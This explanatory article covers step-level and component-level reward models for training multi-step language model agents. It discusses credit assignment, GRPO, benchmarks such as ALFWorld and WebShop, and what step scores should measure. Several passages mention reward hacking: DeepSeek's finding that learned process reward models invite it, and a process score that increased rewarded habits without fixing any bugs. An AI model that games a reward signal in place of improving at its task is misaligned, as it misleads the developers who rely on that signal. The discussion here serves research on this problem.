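# Process and component-level reward models for multi-step language model agents

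## Agents, rewards and the terms needed to discuss them

A language model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps and receives the result of each action. It may search an online shop, call an airline's booking system or move objects around a simulated house. Developers improve such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. The environment usually supplies only one reward, at the end of the attempt. This can be too coarse for credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps or components caused the final result. Two kinds of finer-grained reward address this problem. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model trained to score individual steps, and a component-level reward scores the output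 of one part of a multi-part agent.

### A household task

ALFWorld, introduced in the paper *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), is a text simulation of furnished rooms. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives "heat mug and put it in cabinet" as a sample task. The agent first reads a description of the room, which lists the shelves, cabinets and appliances but not what they hold, and then types commands. The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) allows ten kinds of command, including "go to", "take", "open", "put" and "heat".

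In a good attempt, the agent might go to shelf 1 and read that a mug is there. It would then take the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to a cabinet, open it and put the mug inside. When a command fails, the simulator returns only "Nothing happens".

A step is one such turn, made up of the agent's reasoning, its action and the observation that follows. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from instruction to end. Choudhury stops each attempt after 30 actions. A rollout is a run of the agent that produces a trajectory or continues one from a given step. The environment here is the simulated house. The policy is the model that chooses the actions, treated as a probability distribution over them. In front of the shelf, for example, it might take the mug with probability 0.9 and walk on with probability 0.1. The outcome reward is a score for the end result, here 1 if the heated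 mug is in the cabinet and 0 if it is not.

Outcome rewards can give partial credit. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) reward the final purchase with the fraction of the customer's requirements that it meets, multiplied by a factor that depends on whether it is the right type of product. A customer who wants waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars has four requirements, so the right sneakers in the wrong colour earn 3/4. With partial credit, the average reward can be much higher than the share of perfect purchases. The best agent in *WebShop* averaged 62.4 points out of 100 but made a perfect purchase only 28.7% of the time.

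### The turn-level decision process

Choudhury and Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, describe the agent's situation in nearly the same mathematical form. (Choudhury's method is also called AgentPRM. The two are different methods.) At step $t$ the state is the history so far:

$$s_t = (u, o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $u$ is the instruction, each $o$ an observation and each $a$ an action. The policy $\pi$ draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the environment returns $o_{t+1}$, and both join the history to make $s_{t+1}$. The state has to be the whole history because the agent never sees the whole house. Standing at a closed cabinet with a mug in hand, it needs to know whether it has already been to the microwave.

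The reward $r_t$ is zero at every step until the last, $T$, when the environment gives an outcome reward between 0 and 1. Training aims to maximise the expected sum $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes a late success worth less than an early one. With $\gamma = 1$ and an outcome reward of either 0 or 1, the expected sum is the probability of success.

An action in this scheme is a stretch of text, perhaps forty tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning followed by five of command. Choudhury therefore distinguishes two nested decision processes. The model chooses the next token at the token level and a whole action, such as going to the microwave, at the turn level. For an agent, a step is a turn. Most software for training language models on human feedback was written for single responses and works only at the token level.

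### Reward models and values

In ALFWorld a rule in the simulator can check the cabinet. Where no such rule exists, a learned model can stand in for it. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads the instruction and a whole trajectory $\tau$ and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. A PRM reads the history up to a step and scores the action taken there:

$$\text{ORM: } R_\theta(u, \tau) \qquad\qquad \text{PRM: } R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

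Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) are usually trained with much the same loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the ORM loss as the binary cross-entropy $-[y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)]$, where $r$ is the predicted probability of success and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A PRM can use the same expression summed over steps, with a label $y_t$ for each step. PRMs take more labeling work, because an ORM needs only one label per trajectory, which an automatic check often supplies, while a PRM needs one per step, and somebody has to decide what a step's label means.

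The boundary between ORMs and PRMs is blurry because many ORMs also produce a running estimate partway through a trajectory. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classifies unclear cases by the labels used in the loss. If each step has its own label, the model is a PRM, even when those labels come from the results of rollouts.

Three quantities from reinforcement learning make "a good step" precise. The action value, $Q$, is the expected final reward after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy:

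$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \;\Big|\; s_t, a_t\Big]$$

The state value, $V$, is the average of $Q$ over the actions that the policy might take in that state:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[Q^\pi(s_t, a)\big]$$

The advantage, written $A^\pi_t$ for the action at step $t$, is how much better the action is than that average:

$$A^\pi_t = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

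Suppose the agent holds a cold mug. With probability 2/3 it goes to the microwave and then succeeds 75% of the time. With probability 1/3 it goes straight to the cabinet, but it still notices the omission and succeeds 45% of the time. The state value is then 0.65, and the advantage is +0.10 for going to the microwave and −0.20 for going to the cabinet. These values depend on the agent's policy, so an agent that never noticed its omissions would have a $Q$ of zero for the cabinet.

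Xi and colleagues calculate the advantage of a step as the change in $Q$ since the previous step. This works if the same action in the same state always has the same result, no reward arrives before the end, and $\gamma = 1$, because the value of a state then equals the action value of the step that led to it. This method fails where the environment is random. Choudhury defines a PRM as an estimate of $Q$, but a step score can also measure other things, and the choice of what to measure affects what an agent learns from the score.

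### Three training algorithms

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets an advantage without learning a value function. For each task the current policy produces a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token the model wrote in the attempt receives this number. If two of eight attempts at the mug task succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successes get about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If the model finds the mug quickly but then forgets to heat it, every token in that attempt gets about −0.6, including those from the quick search. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DeepSeekMath*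 also describes a variant that normalises step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. This variant did better than the outcome version on two mathematics benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also removes the incentive to move any action's probability far from its old value in one update. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to favour the preferred one more strongly than a reference model does. DPO uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

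### One model or several components

In Choudhury's experiments, a single model with 3 billion parameters writes both the reasoning and the command at every step. Other agents are divided into components, each with its own input and output. For the mug task, a planner might write "find a mug, heat it, put it in a cabinet", and an executor would turn each line into commands. *ADaPT* (2023) describes such an agent, in which each run of the executor starts from the state the previous run left. After a failure, a reflector reads the attempt and writes advice for the next one, perhaps that the mugs were on the shelf, not the counter. Reflexion, a well-known agent with a reflector, therefore needs several tries at the same task, and Choudhury warns that its success rate is not comparable with that of agents that get only one.

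Steps and components divide a trajectory in different ways. One plan may govern twenty steps, and a single step may pass through several components. Shridhar and colleagues' agent, BUTLER, shows why dividing by component matters. It has a text model that chooses commands, a vision module that turns camera images into sentences, and a controller that turns commands into movements. It completed 10% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. With a perfect vision module and controller but the same method for choosing commands, it completed 26%. The 10% success rate alone does not show how much the vision module and controller contributed to the failures.

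### From mathematics to agents

Early work on process supervision of language models focused on mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first full comparison with outcome supervision, using grade-school problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 16.6% of the problems wrong, while one trained to imitate human solutions line by line got 14.8% wrong. In both cases, an outcome reward model (ORM) picked the best of 96 samples. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among correct answers, 12.4% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 4.4% of the second's. To train a process reward model (PRM), the researchers asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Using the PRM instead of the ORM to pick the second model's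 answers lowered the error rate only from 14.8% to 14.1%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used far more labels and harder problems. People marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. Using the resulting PRM to choose among many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, clearly more than using an ORM. The two models had learned from different data, so the researchers also trained smaller models on identical solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. However, the human labels were expensive, and *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong ones at about 20%.

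*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled solution steps without human labellers. A model wrote eight completions from each step. Under "hard" labelling, the step counted as good if any completion reached the known answer; a "soft" label is the fraction that did. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on the resulting step scores raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using an ORM. Lightman's labellers judged whether a step was correct, whereas the soft label estimates the chance of success from that step onward, which is an action value. Agent researchers have mostly adopted action values, because agent tasks differ from mathematical reasoning in ways that make step correctness hard to apply.

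An agent's actions change an environment outside the model. Adding a line to a proof has a known effect, but an agent learns the effects of a click or a command only after taking the action, and Choudhury stresses that these effects may also be random. Sampling eight completions from the same line of algebra is easy, but sampling eight from the middle of a household task requires returning the house to the same state each time. Some environments, such as WebShop, are deterministic by design, but live websites are not.

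Agents can undo only some of their mistakes. Xi and colleagues give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then presses "back". In WebShop, however, clicking "Buy" ends the attempt. Uesato's and Lightman's labels stop distinguishing between steps after the first error. This suits a derivation that is wrong from that point on, but not an agent that recovers two steps later.

A step is often neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect. An agent looking for a mug may reasonably open a drawer and find it empty. Going to a login page takes an agent away from the page where it is supposed to post a comment, but it can't post without logging in. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the value of a single action has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

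### The benchmarks

Eight test environments recur in research on step and component rewards.

- ALFWorld has six types of household task, with 3,553 tasks for training and 134 for testing in rooms that the agent has not seen.
- WebShop offers 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions, and counts an attempt as a success only if the reward is exactly 1.
- BabyAI, by Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), has 19 levels of increasing difficulty in a small grid world, with instructions in a simplified English.
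- TextCraft, which comes from *ADaPT*, asks for a Minecraft item that the agent must craft from other items, some of which it must craft first; the chains are one to four levels deep in *AgentGym-RL* (2025), and *Multi$^2$* (2026) scores only whether the agent completes the target.
- WebArena-lite is a reduced version of WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository.
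- GAIA poses questions with short, checkable answers that take web browsing, file reading and other tools to find.
- tau2-Bench simulates customer service, where the agent must follow company policy while a simulated customer talks to it and can also take actions.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right arguments, in single requests and over several turns.

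## Deciding whether a reward for the final result is enough

Each of these environments can score a finished attempt, usually with a rule or test that takes almost no compute. A step-level reward model takes much more work, because someone has to produce labels, train a second model and watch for the agent exploiting it. Whether this is worth doing depends mostly on how often the agent already succeeds and whether its failed attempts differ in ways that a finer score could capture.

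### How much one number per attempt leaves out

Suppose an agent tries the mug task eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives every step in the successful attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and every step in the failed attempts about −0.38. This penalizes the good steps in the failed attempts. If the successful attempt opened the same empty drawer three times, GRPO also reinforces the redundant openings. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) identifies these as the two errors that come from spreading a final reward over all steps.

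With enough attempts, the errors average out. In the earlier example, going to the microwave led to success 75% of the time, while the average success rate from that point was 65%. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an attempt that includes the trip gets +0.35 if it succeeds and −0.65 if it fails. The average is 0.75 × 0.35 − 0.25 × 0.65 = +0.10, which is the true advantage. But individual results have a standard deviation of about 0.43, so it takes about 75 such attempts to reduce the standard error to 0.05. An accurate step score would give the same information after one attempt.

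The scatter matters more as attempts get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns. Contexts in *Forge*, MiniMax's system for training agents, reach 200,000 tokens. At these lengths, one wrong tool call at turn 3 can bring the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a reward of 0 or 1, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than for a single response. That figure is a rule of thumb, but the ratio does get worse as turns are added.

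Averaging over attempts doesn't help if none of them succeed. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate and eight attempts, this is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

| Success rate on a task | Groups of eight that all fail | Groups of eight that all succeed | Groups that GRPO can learn from |
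|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 95% | 0% | 66% | 34% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that got stuck in this way. The run trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs in which hidden tests check the agent's fix. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and in nearly every group, every attempt failed. The developers had already fixed several causes of instability, and the run no longer broke down, but its average reward was no higher after 146 updates than after 16.

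### What people found in failed attempts

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many good steps a failed attempt contains. Five models produced 1,000 trajectories on four benchmarks, and two trained annotators independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. The annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. One benchmark, HotpotQA, consists of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents.

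| Benchmark | Correct steps in failed attempts | Neutral steps in failed attempts | Wrong steps in failed attempts | Wrong steps in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.9% | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| tau2-Bench | 47.3% | 4.7% | 48.0% | 8.0% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 10.2% | 62.6% | 12.4% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 9.9% | 64.6% | 14.0% |

Failed attempts on tau2-Bench averaged 15.8 steps, of which seven or eight were correct. In a group with one success and seven failures, GRPO would therefore make about 50 correct steps less likely. On GAIA and HotpotQA, most steps in failed attempts were wrong, so penalizing the whole attempt is less misplaced there.

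Part of that difference may come from the labelling rule. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Agents that give up early also get a high share of correct steps. The smallest of the five models had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it stopped on hard tasks before making more mistakes. The share of correct steps therefore measures how much of the penalty falls on correct steps, but gives little indication of how close the agent came to succeeding.

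### When a denser signal adds information

It is tempting to conclude that any score for intermediate steps would help. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give a condition that such a score has to meet. (Li works at Pine AI, a company whose assistant makes phone calls and deals with customer service for its users. The paper argues from the needs of agents of that kind, although its experiments use simulated tasks and standard benchmarks.) The argument starts from the fact that GRPO can learn only from differences within a group. Let $O$ be an attempt's outcome reward, $\Phi$ its process score and $\beta$ the weight on that score, so that the total reward is $R = O + \beta\Phi$. The variance of the reward within a group $G$ is then

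$$\text{Var}_G(R) = \text{Var}_G(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}_G(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}_G(O, \Phi)$$

When every attempt fails, $O$ is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero and only $\beta^2\,\text{Var}_G(\Phi)$ remains. The process score then helps only if the attempts reach different intermediate states and those states get different scores. For example, if three of eight failed attempts pick up the mug and five never find it, a score for holding the mug separates the three from the five. The advantages are still zero if none of the eight finds the mug, because all eight get the same score.

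If GRPO normalises the combined reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight $\beta$ in a group where every attempt fails. The score then determines the whole update, even if $\beta$ is small. Li and Shi avoid this by normalising the two rewards separately.

Li and Shi's positive result comes from theorem proving. The proof-checking program Lean verifies each move and reports how many goals are still unproved, and the process score rewards each verified drop in that number. On algebra problems from miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this score reached 90% success in 4.4 iterations on average, compared with 7.0 for the outcome reward alone. Both versions ended at 100%, but one of the five outcome-only runs broke down during training. At 30 billion parameters the figures were 5.4 and 8.5 iterations, and three of the five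 outcome-only runs broke down. A more stable optimiser prevented the breakdowns but needed 19.2 iterations. The process score made training faster and more reliable without raising the final success rate. An earlier single run had suggested a speed-up of 2.4 times, but the result reversed when Li and Shi repeated the same configuration.

The mechanism is clearer in a chain of file operations, where the base agent completed the four-stage version about 8% of the time. With the outcome reward alone, 65% of updates came from groups in which every attempt failed and received the same reward. Scoring verified progress cut this share to 8%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards such groups and samples new ones, reduced it only to 54% and generated 5.6 times as many attempts.

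Li and Shi found that a process score added no information to the final result in software repair. The natural measure of progress is the fraction of failing tests that the agent's fix makes pass. But two-thirds of the 48 SWE-bench problems they examined have only one failing test, so the fraction is the same as the outcome. On the remaining third, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts without getting any of the failing tests to pass. Its process score was therefore always zero, and training on it would have changed nothing.

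A score can also vary within a group without leading to success. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on other software bugs, using a score that rewarded good habits, such as running tests, and penalized bad ones, such as repeating a failed command. Productive actions per attempt rose from about 1.5 to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, partly because the score rewarded those actions, but the number of bugs fixed stayed at essentially zero.

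Step rewards also have to lead the agent toward the best final outcome, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a condition for this. The actions with the highest expected total step reward, counted from that action onward, must also be the best actions for the final outcome. The condition applies to this total, not to the action's own score. If that total is highest for a worse action, an agent that learns the step rewards perfectly will do worse at the task.

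### When the agent never succeeds

Some behavior is so unlikely that the agent never produces it, so rewards cannot reinforce it. In another of Li and Shi's tasks, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The base agent never read the access-control file, even when the prompt told it the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone therefore ended with zero success. A single demonstration raised success on unseen versions of the task to 100%.

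Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same limit when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve a pathfinding puzzle in a single response. The model never solved graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. One method they tried, VinePPO, estimates the advantage of each reasoning step by sampling continuations before and after it. No continuation succeeded, so every step's advantage was also zero. They then tried a related method in which stronger models wrote the continuations. This produced nonzero advantages 50% to 60% of the time, but the trained model often repeated characters and still solved none of the graphs.

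Training succeeded with the plain outcome reward once the data included easier puzzles. Graphs with five branches of five nodes taught the model skills that carried over to the hard graphs. Graphs with only two branches, or with paths of only two nodes, were too easy to help on their own, but a mixture of all the sizes worked, so nobody had to guess the right difficulty in advance. On small graphs, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start, all the methods succeeded. VinePPO needed fewer iterations on these than the plain outcome reward, but each iteration took about five times as long.

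This is a toy problem without an environment, but the arithmetic also applies to agents. A step score that estimates the chance of success from the agent's own continuations is uninformative until some of those continuations succeed. Such scores are most useful when success is rare but does occur.

### Several components, one reward

Dividing the agent into components makes the final reward harder to interpret. Suppose a planner writes eight plans for the mug task, four good and four bad, and the executor carries out only one of the good plans correctly. The other three good plans receive −0.38, the same as the four bad ones, so the planner learns from a reward that mostly reflects the executor's mistakes. The executor can also lose reward for following a bad plan perfectly.

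As a system gains components, a larger share of its failures occur even though a given component, such as the planner, did its job. If the system needs every component to succeed, and each does so independently 70% of the time, the planner did its job in 41% of failures with two components, 54% with three, and 64% with five. With three or more components, penalizing the planner after every failure is therefore wrong more often than right.

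In practice the components are not independent either. A terse plan may work well with a strong executor and badly with a weak one, so the value of a plan changes as the executor learns. Zhang treats this coupling, where one agent's action changes what another does next, as a separate difficulty. Of the 42 methods the survey examined in full, only seven address it, while 32 address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

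### The case for keeping the outcome reward

The best-known decision against process rewards is DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model mainly with rewards for correct final answers, and lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, since automatic labels might not be good enough and human labels do not scale. They also wrote that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" (raising the score without improving at the task) and that retraining it requires more computation and complicates training. They found PRMs good at reranking finished answers and guiding search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the added computation. They gave no figures for this comparison,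 and cautioned that their failure did not show the approach to be unworkable.

These objections apply unevenly to agents. An agent's steps are easy to define because each is a turn. Step labels have also become easier to obtain, at least for reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that judged each step of a solution before predicting whether the final answer was right, and was rewarded only for the prediction. The model became a strong judge of steps after training on 3,200 solutions with only outcome labels. The objection about reward hacking still stands. R1's success with outcome rewards also depended on large models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on competition mathematics.

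DeepSeek later went beyond rewarding final answers. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a model to find flaws in mathematical proofs and used that model's judgments to train the one that writes them. For agents, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) directly compares process rewards with outcome rewards alone in data analysis. The agent trained with process rewards scored 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and 64.84% on TableBench, beating the outcome-only agent on both. The outcome-only agent's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell to about 0.12 after 200 updates, and its reward stopped rising. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. DeepSeek's decision is therefore evidence about one setting in early 2025 and does not settle the matter for agents.

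A simpler use of the outcome reward is to keep the successful attempts and fine-tune the agent to imitate them. *Beyond Policy Optimization* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used this method as the last of three training stages for an 8-billion-parameter agent. The agent first learned from reasoning written by a stronger model, then from synthetic tasks of increasing difficulty. Most of the gain came from the stronger model's data. Average success across ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, rose from 44.9% to 80.6% after the first stage, 85.2% after the second and 88.2% after the third.

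Wang and colleagues also compared their method with reinforcement learning on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 77.7%. Adding DPO lowered this to 73.5% and adding GRPO lowered it to 64.4%, while the full method reached 85.2%. The supervised model has the same scores as their first-stage agent, so DPO and GRPO apparently didn't use the synthetic tasks, which gives the full method some advantage in this comparison. Even so, filtering alone raised the agent's score from 79.6% to 85.2%, a solid gain for a method that needs no reward model.

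Filtering avoids only half of the credit assignment problem, although Wang and colleagues say it avoids the problem entirely. Imitating only successful attempts gives each of their steps a weight of 1 and each step of a failed attempt a weight of 0. Good steps in failed attempts no longer count against the agent, but it learns nothing from them. Filtering still reinforces wasteful and wrong steps in successful attempts, and by Fan and colleagues' count for AgentProcessBench, these wrong steps make up 4% to 14% of the total. Filtering also needs some successes to begin with.

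An outcome reward can give partial credit. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on TravelPlanner, in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary that has to satisfy many constraints. They tried three rewards. The sparse one gave credit only to a plan that met every constraint. The middle one also gave credit for meeting all the constraints in a category, and the dense one added credit for the fraction of constraints met. A plan that meets every constraint gets the highest reward under all three, so partial credit does not change which behavior is best. *Planner-R1* calls the dense reward "process-level", but that reward scores only the finished plan, not individual steps.

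| Reward | Plans meeting every constraint, 8 billion parameters | Plans meeting every constraint, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Middle | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Sparse | 0.0% | 44.3% |

Each figure is an average over five runs of 500 updates. The smaller model collapsed in all five runs with the sparse reward and in three of five with the middle one. For the larger model, the differences between rewards are well within the margin of error, although its results varied more as the reward became sparser. Before training, the larger model met every constraint only 0.6% of the time. At that rate, about 95% of groups of eight would contain no successes, yet the model still began to learn from the sparse reward. A low initial success rate is therefore a warning, but it does not prove that outcome rewards will fail. The smaller model needed partial credit, but giving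 it at the end required no step labels or learned reward model.

### Checks to run on the base agent

Developers can largely judge whether a reward for the final result is enough by running the untrained agent eight times on each of about fifty tasks, with the same sampling settings that training will use, and counting the groups of eight that contain both successes and failures. The average success rate can be misleading. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time on every task produces a mixed group 34% of the time. An agent that solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and never solves the others has the same average, but only about 10% of its groups are mixed.

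If many groups of attempts contain both successes and failures, and the attempts are short, it makes sense to train first on the outcome reward or on only the successful attempts. If almost no groups are mixed in this way, easier tasks, a few demonstrations or partial credit for the final result are worth trying before building a reward model.

The next task is to test the proposed step score on the attempts already collected. This doesn't require a trained model yet. A count of completed subgoals or a few dozen hand-labelled trajectories is enough. If the failures in a group nearly all get the same score, the score will add little. Li and Shi found close to no benefit where the variance in scores among failures was close to zero, and large benefits in the few cases where it was high. In groups with both successes and failures, the successes should score higher. If they don't, the score probably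 rewards the wrong things.

An afternoon spent reading failed attempts can also help with this decision. Step scores help most when the typical failed attempt contains many good steps and one fatal mistake. If the agent usually goes wrong at the second step and never recovers, a penalty on the whole attempt is already close to right. For an agent with several components, you can rerun the failed tasks with one component's output replaced by that of a stronger model or a person, much as the ALFWorld experiments substituted a perfect vision module and controller. If replacing the plans sharply raises the success rate, the planner is the component that needs a better reward.

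The baseline is the last thing to settle in advance. Runs that use the step score should beat outcome-only runs with the same total number of attempts, including any used to produce labels. The comparison should cover several runs, because the 2.4-fold speed-up that Li and Shi first saw came from a single one.

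## Choosing what a step score should measure

Before training a step-level reward model, developers have to decide what its scores should measure. A score can record whether the step was correct. It can also estimate the agent's chance of success after the step, which is the action value, or how much the step changed that chance, which is the advantage. Xi and colleagues call these promise and progress. A score can also be a reader's judgment of whether the step helped, did nothing or did harm. The same step can rate well on one of these measures and badly on another.

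### One attempt scored in four ways

Suppose a web agent has to post a comment in a forum and starts with a 0.40 chance of success. It leaves the discussion page, logs in and returns, which raises the chance to 0.55. It then clicks the wrong button and lands on a settings page, where the chance falls to 0.35 because it sometimes gets lost there. Pressing "back" raises the chance to 0.60, slightly higher than before the mistake, because the agent now knows what the wrong button does. Finally, it posts the comment.

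| Step | Promise | Progress | Correct so far, as in a proof | Effectiveness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in | 0.55 | +0.15 | Yes | +1 |
| Clicks the wrong button | 0.35 | −0.20 | No | −1 |
| Presses "back" | 0.60 | +0.25 | No | +1 |
| Posts the comment | 1.00 | +0.40 | No | +1 |
| Sum | 2.50 | +0.60 | | +2 |

Within a single state, promise and progress always rank the available actions in the same order, because progress is each action's promise minus the same state value. Xi and colleagues argue that a reward model should measure both, and give the login as an example of a necessary detour that a score based on closeness to the discussion page would penalize. But an accurate promise score already favors logging in, because it depends on what the agent can do afterwards. Choudhury also found little practical difference. On ALFWorld, reward models trained to rank actions and reward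 models trained to predict action values led to similar success rates, although the ranking models had less data because they could use only states that the agent had visited several times.

Promise and progress can rank steps differently when the steps start from different states. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from beam search, which keeps only the few best partial solutions after each step. One candidate step starts from a promising state and lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Another starts from a weaker state and raises it by 0.20. Ranking by promise keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one, because promise combines the quality of the step with the quality of the state before it. Progress measures only the change the step makes, so it is the better measure of whether an action was good. Promise still matters for deciding which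 unfinished attempt to continue, and Setlur and colleagues use a weighted sum of both.

### Why an undone click is not an error in the mathematical sense

In mathematics, a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies this definition to all the steps so far rather than to each step alone, because later steps inherit the error. Under that rule, every step after the wrong click in the table counts as wrong, including the one that completes the task.

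But posting the comment does not depend on anything the agent did on the settings page. Once the agent has pressed "back", the wrong click has added two steps and a temporary risk of getting lost. Over those two steps, the progress score falls by 0.20 and then rises by 0.25.

In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues draw the opposite contrast, pointing out that backtracking can often repair a mathematical error, while a tool call may send an email or permanently delete a file. Both descriptions are accurate, but for different actions. A correctness label treats a stray click and a deleted file the same, whereas the chance of success falls slightly after the click and drops to zero after the deletion if the task needs the file. However, promise and progress reflect damage only if it affects the outcome reward. If the agent deletes a file that the task doesn't need, neither score changes, so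 developers who care about such damage need a separate check.

Fan and colleagues' own labels are a compromise. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes correcting an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as trying a valid web address that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged. People can assign these labels without running the agent again, but the labels are coarse. Logging in and posting the comment both get +1, although one raised the chance of success by 0.15 and the other by 0.40.

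### What happens when the scores are added up

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so developers who use step scores as rewards must also consider what the scores add up to. Suppose the agent reloads the page twice before posting, while its chance of success is 0.60. Each reload adds 0.60 to the sum of promise scores, which rises from 2.50 to 3.70, but adds nothing to the sum of progress scores. Promise already estimates all future reward, so summing it counts the same eventual success once per step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses of this kind can favor longer attempts. Effectiveness labels give the reloads no credit, but ten small useful searches would still score more than two good ones.

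Progress scores avoid this problem because they telescope. If $V_0$ is the chance of success at the start and $V_k$ is the chance after step $k$, then over $n$ steps

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_n - V_0$$

All the values between the first and the last are added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. A successful attempt from this starting point therefore totals 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, and a failed one totals −0.40, whatever the route or the number of steps.

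Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a more general result, known as the potential-based shaping theorem. Let the potential $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add to its reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the task's own discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then optimal without it, and vice versa. This is because the new action values are $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which subtracts the same number from every action in a state and leaves their order unchanged. The theorem also holds in random environments. Ng and colleagues showed that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless something more is known about the task.

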